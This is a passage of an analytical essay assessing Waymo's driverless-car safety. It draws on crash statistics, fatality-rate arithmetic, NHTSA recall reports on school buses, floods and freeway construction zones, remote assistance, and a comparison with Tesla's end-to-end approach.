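| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, an ordinary type of crash. Single-vehicle crashes, which should include most collisions with objects in the road, almost disappeared. These results count against the first premise, at least on city streets. They do not refute it, because the crash categories do not show what led to each crash, and a rear-end collision can begin with a car braking for something unusual.

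### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, which include minor scrapes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report to the police. They therefore read 736 descriptions of incidents involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

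That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's cars therefore crashed about 68% less often, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The researchers considered the Waymo car the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and a possible one in another 5. In 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car. If the later crashes follow the same pattern, other people's driving causes much of the remaining harm, and a better world model in the taxi could prevent only some of it.

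Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

In San Francisco, the comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the baseline. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Even against the lower figure, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes.

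The IIHS study relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even this mileage is barely enough to judge them. On American roads, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles of driving. If a fleet had the same death rate r, the chance that it would cover m miles without a death is

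P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

For 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as people, this chance has to fall to 5%:

m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's total is just short of that distance, but the calculation applies only to a record without deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as a single count because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

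Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Failing it would therefore be only weak evidence that a fleet was no safer than people.

The number of miles needed also depends on the human baseline. The national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed. In the IIHS data, which cover city streets and count each vehicle involved in a fatal crash, the human rate was about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

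Waymo's total also combines years of software versions. A new version can introduce a fault into every car at once, and miles driven on earlier versions would not reveal it.

### The always-attentive driver

Companies can make up for the shortage of fatal crashes by simulating them. In 2022, Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* compared Waymo's software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. The model takes its response times from Waymo's work on surprise and is more consistent than any real person.

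Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. It put its software, and then the model driver, in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for the model driver.

This is a more demanding standard than the average human driver, but the percentages suggest a small sample, since they would fit 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, for example. Waymo built both the simulation and the model driver, and the software is now several years out of date. The test also used crashes that had already happened to people in one city, so it measures fast reactions better than the handling of strange situations.

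### Five recalls in a year

Waymo's recalls show more clearly what its cars still get wrong. A recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix them with a software update, without taking them to a garage.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for school buses but set off again too early | New software, installed in November |
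| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | New software; freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

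The school-bus case began with a Waymo car in Atlanta that drove around the front of a stopped bus and down its far side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025. It noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and said similar incidents were likely to have happened before.

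NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software version released on 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. Waymo had earlier programmed the cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and this rule had caused no such problem before the predictions changed. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car could then drive on to clear the road.

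The error therefore came from a separate prediction component, the kind of part that supporters of explicit world models want. Keeping prediction separate may also have made the error easier to find. Engineers identified the cause in October, and every affected car had new software by 17 November.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all issued within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need a century to cover that distance, but a large fleet covers it in days. None of the incidents caused a collision. Waymo considered the new software sufficient and refused a request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

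Cars continued to pass school buses after the update, and the Austin school district counted 19 violations, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had worked, and the query is still open. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register compiled from press reports, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

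Flooding exposed a different weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Its software did not treat the water as dangerous enough to stop for.

### Closed freeways

The construction-zone recall followed two groups of incidents described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. The report does not establish whether the software missed the construction zones, gave too much priority to other hazards, or both.

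Waymo stopped freeway driving and installed new software from 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed nine days later.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

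California then banned Waymo from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. On 18 November, Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide, and two days later it issued the last two recalls. One concerns the closed lanes, and the other junctions where police or city workers direct traffic by hand.

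The June update clearly did not solve the problem, because the fault returned. The update may still have made the fault less frequent, but the recall reports do not give the freeway miles driven before and after it, which are needed to compare incident rates.

### Familiar hazards in new arrangements

Driving manuals cover school buses, flooded roads, rows of cones and a police officer's raised hand. The objects in the recalls were all of kinds that people had anticipated. The difficulty came from their arrangement, such as cones that closed one lane while another hazard lay nearby, or a stopped bus that the software classified as blocked by the car.

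This supports Koopman's view that many edge cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things, but it gives less support to the claim that cars need an explicit world model to cope with novelty. In several of the faults, the cars seem to have prioritized the wrong thing. The car in the flood had already detected the water, and the cars beside the school buses had already stopped. Either a simple rule or a world model that predicted loss of control in deep water would have given the planner a reason to stop.

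The rolling roadblock is the best example for the other side. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when he first encountered one in California, having never heard of the manoeuvre. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car because an officer swerving with the lights on probably did not want to be overtaken. He had no rule for the situation and relied on a general understanding of what police do. That understanding concerns people's intentions more than the motion of objects, so a model that predicted only paths might not have provided it.

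Recalls are also a biased sample of failures, because regulators and engineers look for patterns, and a pattern needs several similar incidents. One car that mishandles a loose sofa does not form a pattern the way seven cars at one set of cones do. The absence of strange objects from the recall reports is therefore weak evidence that the cars handle them well. The low number of single-vehicle crashes is better evidence, because that count would include an injury caused by hitting a sofa even if it happened only once.

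Children running out from behind parked cars are a familiar hazard. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down on seeing them, before any child ran out. Whether the Waymo car had slowed enough is a question for NHTSA's investigation.

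The two crashes that did most damage to earlier self-driving programmes also involved pedestrians. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these crashes were enough to shut programmes down. Pedestrians are about the most familiar hazard on the road, so the Uber death, like most of Waymo's faults, is poor evidence that exotic objects are the main danger. The Cruise crash was closer to a novel situation, since few drivers ever have to decide what to do when a person is trapped under the car.

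Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, described the repeated cycle of failure and repair as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes a similar amount of work. This is more hopeful than the curves for learning from data alone, where the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 would mean that each additional nine takes about 3,700 times as much data as the one before. Engineers can do better because they also find specific faults, write rules and change where the cars drive.

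### Sensors, maps and safe stops

Waymo's cars avoid some of the problems of rare situations without understanding those situations. Lidar, the laser sensor, sends out pulses of light and times their return. If a pulse comes back after 0.67 microseconds, something is 100 metres away. A large object in the lane reflects these pulses whether or not any neural network can classify it. Radar uses the change in the frequency of reflected waves to measure how quickly an object is approaching, and it works in fog and darkness. A car with only cameras has to infer distance and speed from images, and that inference is most likely to fail with an unfamiliar object.

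Detailed maps simplify perception, and they also let staff anticipate hazards for the cars and keep the cars away from them. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo responded by changing its maps and weather controls so that cars would avoid faster roads when flooding was likely. A lasting fix was still in development. In the June recall, the company also added ways for staff to identify planned roadworks before a car reached them.

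A driverless car that cannot continue can stop. Under Level 4, the automation standard that applies to Waymo's cars, a vehicle is expected to reach a safe stop by itself if something fails. On a city street, stopping is often a good response to a scene the car cannot interpret, much as it is for the person in Marcus's example who waits for the parade to pass. But other traffic can run into a stationary car, and Waymo cars were standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Even so, other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars about 40% less often than they rear-ended cars driven by people, though the difference could be due to chance.

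A freeway offers less protection because stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. At 65 mph a car travels nearly 300 metres in ten seconds, which leaves little time for slow reasoning or for consulting a control room. This may be one reason the faults that forced Waymo to withdraw service occurred on freeways. Waymo's published crash comparison, the strongest evidence for its cars' safety, excludes freeways, where regulators judged the cars unsafe.

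### Remote assistance

Staff in control rooms make some of the hardest decisions. Karpathy argued in the same interview that an empty driver's seat is a little deceptive, because people had been moved "to somewhere where you can't see them". He suspected that these people were more involved than the public realised, but said he knew nothing specific about how Waymo's system worked.

Waymo has since described remote assistance as a way for the car to get more information about unusual or difficult surroundings. It says that this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. Wilson reports that Waymo has assistants in Michigan and a significant number in the Philippines.

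NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. The car then sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so several drivers at the scene broke the law too.

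The car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and sent a request for help, which the argument says learned systems cannot do. The person who should have supplied the understanding it lacked gave the wrong answer. People often miss rare hazards, and they can still miss them when consulted from hundreds of miles away.

Remote help makes the crash record harder to interpret. If an assistant guides a car past a burning vehicle, the miles still count as driverless. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash reports also do not distinguish between advising a car and controlling it directly. The record therefore measures how safe the whole service is, including its staff, rather than how well the software drives alone.

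### Waymo and Tesla

In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president for onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car cannot start over after a mistake. Waymo had also found that its cars detected their surroundings much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any one of them removed.

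Tesla takes the opposite approach, using an end-to-end network with cameras as its only sensors. Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end systems. If Tesla's approach works, it should be cheaper and easier to expand to new places, since the cars wouldn't need costly sensors or detailed maps. Karpathy, who used to work for Tesla, called its strategy the more scalable one.

Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo itself, which has a long head start. Waymo's claims about end-to-end systems come from its own unpublished tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a better network would have passed.

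Waymo's expansion weakens the objection that its method works only in places that engineers have prepared for years. By August 2026 the company was deploying cars to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In Austin and Atlanta, which together account for about 30 million of its miles, Waymo reports 84% and 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Star adds that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. It is unclear how much mapping and local adjustment each new city requires.

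Tesla began a small robotaxi pilot in 2025, but there is no comparable public record of its driverless cars. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures. No federal rule requires them to. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how safe the cars are from an absence of crashes or an alarming video.

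Tesla could show within a few million driverless miles whether cameras and a single network can match Waymo on injuries. By Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes in two million miles on city streets, while a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about 1.3. That fleet would have an 85% chance of no more than two such crashes, compared with about 2% for average human drivers. Comparing deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles.
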